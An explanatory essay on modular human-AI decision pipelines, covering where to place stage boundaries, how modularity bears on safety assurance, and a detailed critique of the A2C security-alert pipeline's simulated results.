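# Modular decision pipelines for human-AI teams: designing, assuring and replacing their stages

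## What a modular human-AI decision pipeline is

A human-AI decision pipeline is a series of steps for deciding cases, in which software handles some steps and people handle others. In a common arrangement, software sorts the cases, a model decides the routine ones, and people decide the rest. The pipeline is modular if its owners can build, test and replace one step without reworking the others. Engineers have divided software this way since at least 1970, and aircraft makers have tried to divide their safety arguments similarly. Doing this with a pipeline that combines trained models and human experts is newer. Much of the appeal is safety. If the steps really are separate, people can check them one at a time, and an argument that the whole pipeline is safe might follow from smaller arguments about each step. But steps affect one another, sometimes in ways that no diagram of the pipeline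 shows.

### Stages, interfaces and routers

Security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks, face more alerts than their analysts can comfortably handle. *A²C* (Tariq, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2024) proposes a pipeline for them. Monitoring software flags suspicious activity and passes on the logs. A program then checks whether the activity resembles the kinds of attack used to train a classifier, a model that gives each case one label from a fixed list. If it does, the classifier labels the threat. If not, the case goes to a human analyst, who can call on an AI assistant when the evidence stays inconclusive.

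Each of these steps is a stage, whether software, a person or both carry it out. The interface between two stages is everything that one passes to the next: the case, any label, the confidence attached to the label, and the evidence. Interfaces tend to include more than is obvious. In the pipeline that Tariq and colleagues describe, the analyst receives the alert, an explanation of why the program turned it away, the probability the classifier would have given each label, and background such as threat reports. All of this is part of the interface because any of it can sway the analyst.

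The router is the stage that decides which stage handles a case. Tariq and colleagues call theirs the rejector, a word from research on models that can decline to answer. A router can also come later in the pipeline. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, test routers that choose between a human answer and an AI answer after collecting both. Deferral means that a model passes a case to a person or another model instead of deciding it. Deferring more cases may improve the first model's record, but a person or another model still has to decide them.

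Pipelines can be much longer than this. *meta-pipe* (2026) describes a ten-stage pipeline in which AI agents carry out systematic reviews, which gather and pool the published studies on a medical question. Each stage has defined inputs, outputs and quality thresholds, and a specified file format at every boundary. At five points, people make decisions such as which studies are eligible, how to settle disagreements in screening, and what the results mean for patients. The file formats are documented, but automatic enforcement is still only planned, so for now the pipeline relies on the agents and their supervisors to follow them.

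### When a stage counts as a module

Almost any process can be drawn as a series of stages, but a stage is a module only if someone can replace it without changing the others. Whether that is possible depends on where the designer put the boundaries between stages.

The classic demonstration is *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972), which divides a small indexing program into modules in two ways. The program takes lines of text, forms every rotation of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the rotations in alphabetical order. The first division follows the flowchart, with a module each for reading the input, rotating the lines, sorting them and printing them, plus a controller that runs the others in turn. The second starts from a list of design choices that are likely to change and hides each choice in its own module.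 For instance, one module stores the lines, and the others can retrieve a given character of a given word through it but have no access to how the text is stored.

Parnas then went through some likely changes. A new input format altered one module in both versions. A new way of packing characters into memory altered every module of the flowchart version, since all of them read the stored text directly, but only the module that stored the lines in the other version. Storing the rotations in full, instead of an index to them, altered the rotating, sorting and printing modules of the flowchart version, but only one module of the other. Parnas called the principle information hiding. Each module hides a design choice from the rest, and its interface reveals as little as possible about its inner workings.

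The two versions could be identical once assembled into a running program. They differ in how people divide the work and what each piece relies on, which is why Parnas describes a module as "a responsibility assignment rather than a subprogram". The evidence is modest, mainly worked examples and some use in teaching, and Parnas admits that the gain in comprehensibility is a subjective judgement. The argument about change is stronger, because a reader can count the modules that each change would affect.

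Parnas concludes that it is "almost always incorrect" to start dividing a system from a flowchart. This is awkward for decision pipelines, which are more or less flowcharts because some steps must follow others. For example, an analyst cannot investigate an alert before it arrives. The steps can stay in order, but order alone is not enough to set good boundaries between them. Each boundary also has to hide something that is likely to change.

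Suppose a security team's classifier attaches a raw score to every label. The router's cut-off depends on that score, and the analysts, who also see it, have learned that 0.8 usually means a real attack. The team then buys a better classifier whose 0.8 means something different. Someone must reset the router, and the analysts must unlearn their habit, so the team cannot replace any of the three steps independently. If the interface had always carried a calibrated probability, with about 80% of the labels marked 80% turning out to be right, the router and analysts would have depended much less on the choice of model. The team could then have replaced the classifier with far fewer changes elsewhere.

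A module is a stage that its owners can replace without changing the other stages, as long as the replacement keeps to the stage's contract. The contract consists of assumptions about the stage's inputs and working conditions, and guarantees that apply when those assumptions hold.

Tariq and colleagues chose a router that exchanges no information with the classifier, "to ensure modular design" and to fit existing systems. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of models that can decline to answer, lists similar advantages, noting that a separate router works with any model and can be added to an existing one. But a separate router is often worse at identifying which cases to turn away, because it cannot always learn from the model's mistakes. Separating two stages also does not make every other stage independent of them. In the pipeline of Tariq and colleagues, a new classifier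 for the same kinds of attack could leave the router unchanged but still change the probabilities shown to the analyst.

### Three claims about assurance

The international vocabulary standard *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2025) defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". The claim must state limits on a defined property, the conditions under which those limits hold, and for how long. "The classifier works well" is too vague, but "The classifier will label at least 98% of familiar alerts correctly over the next six months, provided the log format stays the same" comes much closer. NIST, the US standards agency, adds in its glossary that assurance rests on techniques that generate credible evidence. A safety case combines claim and evidence in a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

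People who favour modular systems make three claims about what modularity does for assurance. All three are plausible, and none is true by definition.

Modularity lets engineers test each part separately. Parnas quotes a 1970 textbook by Gauthier and Pont in which programmers check the integrity of each module independently before assembling the system. Recent work extends the idea from tests to assurance arguments. *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (2025) gives each contract its own piece of the assurance case, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes building a full safety case as a network of reusable modules, with new claims and evidence added for each system. These ways of arranging an argument do not by themselves show that parts that pass individually will also behave well together.

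Rushby (2001), in *Modular Certification*, explains why they might not. Regulators at the time certified an aircraft as a whole, and Rushby asked whether they could certify some components separately. This is difficult because interfaces describe normal operation, while certification is largely about what happens when something breaks. Concorde's tyres, for example, had well-understood interfaces with the rest of the aircraft, which covered the weight they carried on the runway and the heat they gave off after the wheels retracted. No one would have listed the fuel tanks in the wing, yet a disintegrating tyre could pierce them. Finding that hazard required examining the tyres on that particular aircraft. Rushby concludes that modular certification in its most general form is infeasible, but defends a narrower version for software on shared aircraft computers. This version requires barriers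 that stop a failed component from corrupting its neighbours, and assumptions that cover how those neighbours behave when they fail.

The claim that modularity helps people locate faults also goes back to Gauthier and Pont, who wrote that engineers can trace errors to specific modules and so search less of the system. This is only partly true of a decision pipeline, because a log can show which stages handled a case but not always which of them failed. Suppose a router wrongly sends an alert about a new kind of attack to a classifier that has no label for it, and the classifier labels it as something harmless. The router alone is at fault if the classifier's contract covers only familiar attacks, but both are at fault if the contract covers everything that arrives. Without a contract, the two teams can argue about it indefinitely. Tracing a fault therefore depends on a prior agreement about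 what each stage was responsible for.

The third claim, that after a change people need to recheck only what changed, probably matters most to whoever pays for the checking. Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues (2007) make it most clearly in *The Who, Where, How, Why and When of Modular and Incremental Certification*, written for a consortium of aircraft and electronics companies working with the UK Ministry of Defence. The companies found that for all but trivial changes, the cost of recertifying depended on the size and complexity of the whole system, and for many changes it approached or exceeded the cost of the original certification. They wanted the cost to depend on the size of the change instead. As a trial, they wrote a modular safety case for the software of a military aircraft's mission computer, alongside the conventional one.

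The trial covered the first half of the plan, dividing the argument into modules. The process for rechecking only the affected parts was still being developed, and Fenn and colleagues present the saving as a goal. Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat, in *Facilitating the Maintenance of Safety Cases*, later criticised the consortium's process for lacking detailed guidance on handling the impact of changes. A recent version of the idea, *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), labels some claims in advance as starting points for review when an autonomous system changes. Claims that prove invalid or uncertain then become candidates for new evidence, prioritised by cost and by how much safety depends on them.

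All of this assumes that someone can tell which claims a change affects. *The “Small” Change Fallacy for autonomous system safety* (2019) argues that this is not generally easy. A single wrong character can cause a catastrophic failure, so no software change counts as small without a very rigorous analysis, and that analysis may not work where modules depend heavily on one another. Trained models make this harder. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) observe in *Fixes That Fail* that these models rarely behave like software modules, because they lack an explicit specification of what they do. The result is entanglement, a dependence between stages in which changing one alters how well another works.

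### An invented example: 1,000 alerts a day

A numerical example makes these claims easier to test. The example below and its figures are invented, but its setting resembles the one Tariq and colleagues describe. It leaves out their AI assistant and keeps three stages: a router, a classifier and a team of analysts.

The invented team receives 1,000 alerts a day. Of these, 800 are familiar, meaning that their kind appears in the classifier's training data, and 200 are unfamiliar. The router should send familiar alerts to the classifier and defer unfamiliar ones to the analysts. It does so for 95% of the familiar alerts and 90% of the unfamiliar ones. A decision counts as right if it identifies what caused the alert.

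| Invented example | Familiar alerts | Unfamiliar alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per day | 800 | 200 |
| Router sends to the classifier | 95% (760) | 10% (20) |
| Router sends to the analysts | 5% (40) | 90% (180) |
| Classifier is right on | 98% | 0% |
| Analysts are right on | 90% | 70% |

The zero follows from how classifiers work. This one must choose from a fixed list of labels, and the correct label for an unfamiliar alert is not on the list, so any label it assigns is wrong. Tariq and colleagues describe the same behaviour in real classifiers, which tend to assign cases from an unseen class to one of their existing classes.

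One of the router's two kinds of mistake is therefore much worse than the other. Sending a familiar alert to an analyst lowers the chance of a right answer from 98% to 90%, while sending an unfamiliar alert to the classifier lowers it from 70% to 0%. An engineer who tested the classifier alone, on familiar alerts, would record 98% accuracy and miss this difference.

The invented figures are also based on the assumption that every rate stays fixed whatever the other stages do. The analysts get 70% of unfamiliar alerts right whether 50 or 500 arrive in a day, and whether or not they see the classifier's guess. A real team's accuracy might change with either.

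## Choosing where to divide the decision

Instead of a router, a classifier and a group of analysts, the invented security team could have had one stage to collect evidence, one to work out the cause and one to decide what to do. The choice matters because boundaries affect which parts engineers can test and replace separately, and who answers for a mistake. Designers usually divide a decision by function, by the difficulty of the case, by who is accountable, or by how often each part will change, and most real pipelines combine these criteria.

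### Four ways to divide

The best-known division by function comes from aviation and industrial control. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. In a hospital, software might flag abnormal symptoms and suggest a diagnosis, while a doctor chooses the treatment and a pump delivers it. Parasuraman and colleagues say designers should judge an arrangement first by its effects on the people in it, then by the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. They put the effects on people first because automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, and can add new coordination tasks.

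This division suits decisions in which every case needs the same steps but the steps differ in risk. For example, reading a server's logs is harmless, while disconnecting the server may stop a business from trading. The boundary can also fall inside what looks like a single task. Hancock (2014), in *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance*, gave 12 professional pilots a simulated targeting task in which a target had to be identified and a weapon selected and released. In one condition the computer did all three steps, and in another it did only part of the sequence, starting with locating and identifying the target.

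Dividing by difficulty, as Tariq and colleagues do, suits work in which most cases are routine and a quick test can pick out the rest. But a case that is hard for a model is not always easier for a person. *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) identifies two reasons why a person and a model might do better together than either would alone: they have different information or different abilities. For example, an analyst may know that the finance department is moving offices this week, which no log records. Where neither reason applies, deferring a hard case just moves it to someone else. The paper adds that researchers have rarely observed such gains, so a team should check that its experts are better than the model on the cases it plans to send them.

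Dividing a decision by accountability puts a boundary wherever responsibility passes to someone else. In *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026) give the example of loan applications, where an AI system analyses the data and scores the risk, and a loan officer decides the borderline cases and communicates the decisions. They argue that people should sign off on consequential decisions because an AI system cannot bear responsibility for harm. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a proposed set of working rules for teams that use AI, goes further and gives every AI output a named human owner. Bara argues that without one, a review after a failure cannot establish who was responsible, and teams learn to avoid blame instead of learning from the failure. This division suits regulated decisions and any decision that someone may later have to defend, but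 it works badly if the accountable person has no time to look at the case.

The last option, which follows Parnas, is to create a separate module for each part that is likely to change. It suits pipelines that combine products from several suppliers and whose owners expect to switch suppliers. It does not settle who should do the work, so a team normally needs one of the other divisions as well.

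The invented alerts show how much the choice affects people's workload. Under the table's assumptions, dividing by function leaves people to choose the response to every alert while software does everything else.

| Invented example | Divided by function | Divided by difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Stages | Collect logs, work out the cause, choose a response, carry it out | Route the alert, then classify it or have an analyst investigate it |
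| Route of one alert | Through all four stages | Through the router and one other stage |
| Alerts that reach people each day | 1,000 | 220 |
| What people decide | The response | The cause |

If the team divides the decision by difficulty, the router sends analysts 220 of the 1,000 daily alerts, of which 180 are unfamiliar and 40 are familiar. This saves people a great deal of work, but nobody looks at the other 780 alerts, including 20 unfamiliar ones that the router sends to the classifier by mistake. If the team divides it by function, a person must decide before every action, which means 1,000 decisions a day. The team could also combine the two by routing alerts by difficulty to work out the cause, then requiring a person's approval only for drastic responses.

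### A procedure for placing the boundaries

A team that has no obvious division to start from can work one out in four steps:

1. List the sub-decisions that together make up the decision.
2. Record what each sub-decision takes from the others.
3. Put boundaries where the least information crosses.
4. Put parts that change together in one module, even if little information passes between them.

The list should come from watching people work. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) recommends field observation and interviews. It describes a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that was about as accurate as human specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand, for reasons its developers discovered only there. The report also calls for a process that maps dependencies, so that an organisation knows which later steps would suffer if an AI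 system failed or got worse. Engineers map the dependencies in complicated products with a design structure matrix, a square table that lists the same parts down the side and across the top.

Here is such a table for the alerts, extended to cover the response. The numbers, which are invented, show how many items of information each row's sub-decision takes from each column's.

| Invented example | Collect logs | Is it familiar? | Which known attack? | What caused it, if unfamiliar? | Which response? |
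|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it familiar? | 40 | | list | | |
| Which known attack? | 40 | 1 | | | |
| What caused it, if unfamiliar? | 40 | 1 | | | |
| Which response? | 2 | | 2 | 3 | |
| Carry it out | | | | | 2 |

The fewest items cross the boundary before carrying out the response: only the action and the machine to apply it to. The next fewest, seven, cross the boundary just before choosing the response: two facts about the affected machine, the classifier's label and probability, and the analyst's finding, confidence and remaining doubts. Both are good places to divide the decision. With a division at the second, the team could rewrite its policy on responses without changing anything that identifies attacks.

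The other boundaries are harder to decide because the third and fourth steps of the procedure give conflicting results. Forty items cross the boundary after log collection, which under the third step is a reason not to divide there. But another company supplies the monitoring software and changes it on its own timetable, so the team should probably divide there anyway and set a fixed format for the 40 items.

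The opposite happens between the router and the classifier, which are more closely linked than they look. For each alert, the router passes the classifier only its verdict that the alert is familiar. But the router also needs the list of attacks in the classifier's training data (the entry marked "list"). This dependence is easy to overlook because the list does not travel with each alert, but when the team trains the classifier on a new kind of attack, the router must change too. The fourth step would put the two in one module. If the team wants to keep them separate, for example to test the router on its own, it should include the list in the interface and give the list a version number, so that a new list at least triggers a check of the router.

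The analysts are a separate stage because only people can do that part of the work. They need 41 items, nearly everything the pipeline has. Moving the boundary would not change this, so the team can only make sure that the items reach them.

Counting items is crude because one item can matter more than the other 39, and the table contains only the dependencies that someone thought of. The number of alerts waiting for the analysts, for instance, may affect their accuracy but is not an item in any record. In Rushby's example, the Concorde's tyre and fuel tank had a dependency of this sort. The table is a good way to choose boundaries, but it cannot be used to prove that nothing else crosses them.

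### Where published designs put their boundaries

The clearest example of dividing by what will change is H4H (Martinez, Crockett and Grissom, 2024), a software architecture from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory for prototypes that combine people and machines. In their example, a soldier's headset displays threats that a ground vehicle has detected. Each piece of hardware has an adapter, a small program that translates between the hardware and the rest of the system. The vehicle's adapter publishes sensor data to one channel. A threat-detection program reads that data and publishes alerts to a second channel, which the headset's adapter reads. Every channel has a fixed data type. To replace the ground vehicle with a drone, engineers write a new adapter, and Martinez and colleagues say no other part would need to change.

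A fixed data type specifies the format of the data passed between stages, but not its meaning. Engineers may therefore be able to replace one stage without changing the next stage's code, yet still make the decision worse. For example, a drone sees from above what a ground vehicle sees from the side. If the threat-detection model was trained on ground-level images, the drone's images could have the correct data type and still produce much worse detections. Martinez and colleagues report promising early results from a test bed with headsets, drones and ground vehicles, but give no figures for cost or performance.

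Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, are more concerned with who has authority over each task. They define five levels of autonomy. At Level 0 analysts do everything by hand. At Level 1 software ranks alerts or recommends actions, and at Level 2 it prepares responses but waits for approval of critical ones. At Level 3 it acts alone and refers unusual cases to people, and at Level 4 people mainly audit it. Blocking a known malicious address gets an autonomy score of 0.8 to 1, sorting phishing emails 0.4 to 0.7, and investigating an attack on a previously unknown flaw 0.1 to 0.3. The score comes from a formula:

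A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

Here A is autonomy, C is the complexity of the task, R is its risk and T is trust in the system. C, R, T and the weights λ₁ and λ₂ all range from 0 to 1. Trust is a weighted average of the system's explainability, past performance and certainty.

At full trust, the formula always gives complete autonomy, however dangerous the task. In an invented example, a difficult and dangerous task has C = 0.8, R = 0.9 and both weights at 0.5. Raising trust from 0.5 to 0.9 increases autonomy from 0.575 (Level 2) to 0.915 (Level 4). The formula can also give a negative value, because the two weights can add up to more than 1. A team that used it would need a separate cap on autonomy for high-risk tasks. It would also need to measure trust separately for each task, so that a good record on phishing emails did not increase autonomy in a ransomware attack.

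The levels also make a boundary movable. Raising the level changes the pipeline, even if nobody edits any code. This matters for assurance because evidence that a classifier works well when analysts check all its output does not show that it works well when they check only the exceptions.

Mohsin and colleagues tried the framework in simulated attacks on a port, with an AI assistant working alongside the defenders. They report that false positives fell from 70% to 35%, investigation time from three hours to one, and response time from eight hours to 90 minutes. The case study doesn't describe a comparison team working without the assistant, so practice or differences between the attacks could explain some of the improvement. The figures also don't separate the effect of the levels from the effect of having an assistant at all.

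Gonzalez and colleagues divide the work by mental function instead, into reasoning, memory and attention. People supply judgement, context and accountability, while AI systems check for consistency, retrieve past cases and monitor large streams of data. The framework also includes a coordination layer, in which people decide who has authority and when to escalate a case, and AI systems keep the workflow and records in order. It draws on findings from many fields but contributes no new data. The framework is less useful for placing boundaries between stages than for dividing the labour within them, because every stage of the alert pipeline needs some of all three functions. For example, an analyst investigating an alert has to notice the odd log entry, remember similar incidents and reason about the cause.

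None of these designs comes with a direct comparison between ways of dividing the same work, but *Human-Machine Social Hybrid Intelligence* (Melih, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports one. In its simulation, teams had an hour to contain a chemical spill in a city. In the paper's own design, HMS-HI, three experts and five AI agents work from a shared record of the situation. A program proposes who should do each task, people can overrule it, and the agents must attach reasons and evidence to their answers. The paper compares this design with experts alone, agents alone, and an arrangement in which the agents write a complete plan that one person accepts or rejects.

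| Condition | Simulated casualties | Minutes to contain a spill | Resources misallocated | Experts' workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 185.4 | 55.2 | 8.1% | 68.3 |
| Agents alone | 240.1 | 24.1 | 42.5% | not applicable |
| Agents plan, one person accepts or rejects | 112.9 | 41.8 | 19.3% | 81.2 |
| HMS-HI | 31.5 | 29.5 | 5.2% | 24.7 |

The experts' workload was higher in the accept-or-reject condition than when they had no AI. With a single boundary at the end, one person had to check an entire plan without having seen how the agents arrived at it. Experts described this as "total responsibility, but no control". The comparison puts this condition at a disadvantage, though, because a rejection sent the agents back to the beginning.

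It is unclear how reliable these numbers are. Melih and colleagues present the participants as six real people, not simulated ones, with expertise in areas such as emergency response and chemical engineering. But they give no details of recruitment or ethical approval, and their text still refers to one results figure as a "placeholder". The schedule would also have been demanding, because 20 runs in each of the three conditions with human teams, at three experts a run, comes to 30 one-hour sessions per person. That doesn't count the further tests in which the researchers removed parts of the design. Until someone repeats the experiment with better documentation, it is safer to treat it as a source of hypotheses than as evidence that one way of dividing the decision is better than another.

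### Few stages or many

The usual argument for dividing a decision into many stages is that small stages are easier to test and replace, and errors are easier to trace to them. There are also good arguments against dividing a decision at all.

One is that every boundary loses information. A classifier that reads 40 items and passes on one label has thrown most of them away. Information theory makes this precise with a result called the data-processing inequality. Suppose a stage computes Y from the evidence X, and the next stage computes Z from Y alone. Then

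I(cause; Z) ≤ I(cause; Y) ≤ I(cause; X)

where I(cause; Z) is the amount of information that Z carries about the true cause of the alert. However clever the later stage is, it cannot recover what the earlier one discarded.

Small losses at the boundaries between stages add up in a long chain. Suppose, again using an invented figure, that each boundary independently loses decisive information in 1% of cases. A chain of three stages has two boundaries, so about 20 of 1,000 alerts would lose decisive information. A chain of ten stages, the length of *meta-pipe*, has nine boundaries, and about 86 would. If this were the only consideration, a single stage would be best because it has no boundaries.

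But the inequality applies only when the later stage receives nothing except Y. If the analyst can open the original logs, the loss is no longer permanent. When Melih and colleagues tested HMS-HI with parts removed, replacing the shared record with a chat log did the most damage, raising casualties from 31.5 to 142.8. Those figures deserve the same caution as the others, but they are consistent with the theory. Engineers can also recover some of the loss by training a model and its router together, although the two are then harder to replace separately. So this objection limits only the number of boundaries that block evidence. A pipeline can have more stages if the later ones can consult the original record, but each stage that does so also depends on that record's format.

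Giving the later stage everything also has a drawback. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, a working paper, models a person who has some private information and receives a recommendation from an AI system. The more the recommendation adds to what the person already knows, the more it helps, but it does harm to the extent that the person combines the two badly. An analyst who reads the logs and also sees the label a classifier derived from them may count the same evidence twice. This risk is a reason to show where each item came from and to avoid adding stages that only offer another opinion on the same evidence.

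The other main objection is that handovers take time, especially when a person has to take over a case that someone or something else started. Bara notes that an AI system can write a 20-page report in seconds but checking it takes hours, and teams tend to plan only for the writing time. *HAIF* has not been field-tested, so it doesn't measure how long handovers take in practice.

Suppose that an analyst in the invented team needs three minutes to understand an alert before starting useful work. Handovers for the 220 alerts that reach analysts would then take 11 hours a day. If a second analyst had to approve every finding, that would add another 11 hours. If people had to choose the response to all 1,000 alerts, as in the division by function, handovers would take 50 hours a day. Passing an alert from one program to another takes a fraction of a second. The objection about time therefore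 applies to adding human stages, but hardly at all to adding software stages. It is also a reason to let one person follow a case to the end rather than split the investigation among specialists.

Jamieson and Skraaning, writing about levels of automation, have reservations about using experimental data to predict how people will perform in any reasonably complex system. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, that their behaviour is essentially unpredictable, and that designers should develop principles by observing them. If they are right, a dependency table is only a first guess. A team would do better to start with few stages and divide one when it finds a reason to, such as a fault that nobody can trace or a part that keeps changing. The team could also merge stages later, but by then people may have built tests, contracts and job descriptions around the boundary.

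For the invented team, this favours keeping the router, the classifier and the analysts, and giving all three access to the full log record. If the team later automates its responses, it should make choosing the response a separate stage, because only seven items cross the boundary into that stage and a mistake there could shut down a working server.

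## A2C: a four-part pipeline and its tests

The invented pipeline of a router, a classifier and a team of analysts is a simplified version of A2C, which has a fourth stage for cases that the analysts cannot settle. Tariq and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, tested A2C by adding its stages one at a time. The fourth stage's reported contribution follows from a success rate that the researchers chose, so it is not a direct measurement.

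### One alert through four stages

Suppose monitoring software flags a burst of odd network traffic. The alert goes first to A2C's router, which receives a record of the traffic (how long each connection lasted, which service it used and so on) and scores how well the record fits the classifier's training data. If s(x) is the score of alert x and θ is a threshold, the rule is:

- if s(x) ≥ θ, send x to the classifier
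- if s(x) < θ, defer x to the expert

The router has to learn from familiar attacks alone, because no examples exist of attacks that have not happened yet. Methods that learn this way are called one-class methods. MemAE, which did best on network traffic, stores patterns from familiar cases and uses them to rebuild each new case. If the rebuilt version matches the original poorly, the case is probably unfamiliar. Raising the threshold for treating an alert as familiar sends more familiar alerts to people, and lowering it lets more unfamiliar ones through to a classifier that has no category for them.

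An alert that passes goes to the classifier, which takes the same record as input and picks a label from its list. No person looks at the alert. Tariq and colleagues call this the automated mode.

In the augmented mode, an alert that fails goes to the expert with the router's reasons, the classifier's probabilities and any threat reports. The expert can label the alert or, if the evidence is inconclusive, start a collaborative exploration with an AI assistant. The expert asks the assistant to run analyses, the assistant suggests others, and they continue until the expert reaches a decision.

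Tariq and colleagues describe the exploration with Bayes' rule. The expert starts with a belief P(E) and the assistant with a belief P(A), and both update on the evidence O. For the expert,

P(E|O) = P(O|E) × P(E) / P(O)

and the assistant's update has the same form. The equation has no term for how far the expert should trust the assistant, which is probably what matters most when they disagree. It also plays no part in the tests. One test replaces the conversation with a fixed success rate, and the other has language models act it out.

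*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, uses A2C's three modes to describe the field. It concludes that the evidence does not yet support leaving critical security decisions entirely to AI. The survey defines collaboration as people and AI adapting to each other, but A2C's main simulation includes no adaptation.

### Adding the stages one at a time

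The main simulation used four public datasets. Three contain images: MNIST (handwritten digits), FMNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles). The fourth, KDDCup99, is a 1999 set of network traffic records. Tariq and colleagues split the types in each dataset into three groups. They trained the router and classifier on the first group, treated the second as types that only an expert might know, and the third as unknown to both the AI and the expert. In CIFAR-10, for example, the AI knew aeroplanes, birds, deer, frogs and ships, an expert might also know cars, cats and dogs, and neither knew horses or trucks.

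The expert in this simulation is a rule, not a person. It recognises the types on its list and no others, and the list comes in three versions:

- the types that the classifier already knows
- only the second group
- both groups

The researchers treated exploration the same way. They assumed it would resolve 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% of the cases that neither the classifier nor the expert could settle, and calculated the pipeline's score at each rate.

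| A2C simulation | CIFAR-10 | KDDCup99 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone, tested on types it knows | 74.76% | 99.46% |
| Classifier alone, tested on all types | 37.38% | 33.43% |
| Router added, expert knows the classifier's types | 38.27% | 34.61% |
| Router added, expert knows the second group | 61.24% | 32.79% |
| Router added, expert knows both groups | 64.75% | 35.18% |
| Same expert, exploration resolves 50% | 72.99% | 65.71% |
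| Same expert, exploration resolves 75% | 77.12% | 80.97% |
| Same expert, exploration resolves 90% | 79.59% | 90.13% |
| Same expert, exploration resolves 100% | 81.24% | 96.24% |

The scores are F1-scores, which normally balance missed cases against false alarms, but here they behave like the share of cases the pipeline gets right. On CIFAR-10, the classifier's score on all types is exactly half its score on the types it knows, as it would be if half the test cases were of types it could not name. This part of the result is solid but unsurprising.

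Deferral helps much on CIFAR-10 only if the expert knows something the classifier does not. The score rises by more than 27 points with an expert who knows both groups of types, but by less than one point with an expert who knows only the classifier's types.

Deferral hardly helps on KDDCup99, and in one case it does harm. An expert who knows only the second group lowers the score from 33.43% to 32.79%. The best router for this dataset was right 96.41% of the time. If its error rate was the same on familiar attacks, it would have lost about 1.2 points by sending the expert attacks that the classifier would have got right and the expert could not recognise. The second group contains only 5,012 of the dataset's nearly 400,000 attack records, so the expert could recover only about 0.6 points. A human stage can therefore make a pipeline worse even if the person never makes a mistake on the types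 they know.

Tariq and colleagues attribute the small gain from deferral to how the attacks are distributed, and use that small gain to argue for the exploration stage. But the argument depends on how they divided the dataset. The third group has 107,474 records, and in the public dataset 107,201 of those are of a single type, Neptune, which floods a server with half-opened connections. If they had put Neptune in the second group, the expert would have received most of the credit that exploration gets in the table.

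### Where the gain from exploration comes from

Each gain from exploration is the score with exploration minus the score without it, in percentage points. Dividing each gain by its assumed resolution rate gives the same number, apart from rounding.

| Assumed resolution rate | CIFAR-10 gain | Gain ÷ rate | KDDCup99 gain | Gain ÷ rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.24 | 16.48 | 30.53 | 61.06 |
| 75% | 12.36 | 16.48 | 45.79 | 61.05 |
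| 90% | 14.83 | 16.48 | 54.95 | 61.06 |
| 100% | 16.48 | 16.48 | 61.06 | 61.06 |

The table uses the lowest level of expert competence, but the gains at the other two levels are the same to within 0.01 points. All the exploration results for a dataset therefore reduce to one line:

score with exploration = score without it + r × G

where r is the assumed resolution rate and G is 16.48 for CIFAR-10 and 61.06 for KDDCup99. G is roughly the share of test cases that neither the AI nor the expert knows, less those that the router wrongly sends to the classifier. It is a fact about how the researchers divided the data and how well the router works. The rate r is an assumption. Nothing in this simulation could have shown exploration to be useless, because any rate above zero produces a gain.

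The paper's headline figures assume that exploration never fails. Tariq and colleagues report that A2C improves on full automation by as much as 187.9% on KDDCup99, and on deferral alone by 173.6%. Both figures compare a lower score with the 96.24% that the pipeline achieves under that assumption. With a resolution rate of 10%, which they did not try, the formula gives a score of about 41%.

The simulation is still useful for calculating the most that a perfect assistant could add, which is the share of a team's cases that neither its classifier nor its analysts can classify correctly. On CIFAR-10 that maximum is about 16 points. A better classifier might be an easier way to gain as much, since the one in the test was wrong on a quarter of the types it knew.

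The constant G also shows that the simulated stages cannot influence one another. An expert who knows nothing beyond the classifier's list gains as much from exploration as one who knows 15 types of attack. The expert's accuracy does not depend on the number of cases or the classifier's probabilities. Exploration can correctly resolve an open case but never makes a right answer wrong. These assumptions allow the stages' contributions to be added up, which would be useful for assuring a pipeline one stage at a time. But because the simulation assumes this additivity, its results are no evidence that real stages behave this way.

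The KDDCup99 test also does not show whether the pipeline can dismiss false alarms, because the test data included only real attacks. Tariq and colleagues removed normal traffic on the grounds that the router receives only suspicious activity, but in practice much suspicious activity turns out to be harmless. CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study* describes rising volumes of alerts, "many of them false positives", as a cause of missed threats and burnout.

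### GPT-4 in the role of the analyst

The second experiment replaced the assumed rate with actual conversations, with GPT-4 playing both sides. One instance played SentinelBot, an assistant that could write and run code to analyse data. Others played three analysts called Jordan (a novice with less than a year's experience), Alex (one to three years) and John (more than five). Each analyst received past records as background, chosen according to the analyst's competence level, and questioned SentinelBot about a new record until reaching a verdict of normal, intrusion or caution.

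A warm-up used four kinds of record from the familiar data: normal, unusual but normal, intrusion and rare intrusion. SentinelBot alone classified only the normal one correctly. Paired with Alex or John, it classified three correctly and was cautious about the fourth. The main test used one record from each of the seven attack types in the third group. A correct verdict scored 1, caution 0.5 and a wrong verdict 0.

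| Simulated analyst, working with SentinelBot | Knows the classifier's types | Knows the second group | Knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan (novice) | 42.9% | 57.1% | 57.1% |
| Alex (intermediate) | 42.9% | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| John (expert) | 28.6% | 78.6% | 85.7% |

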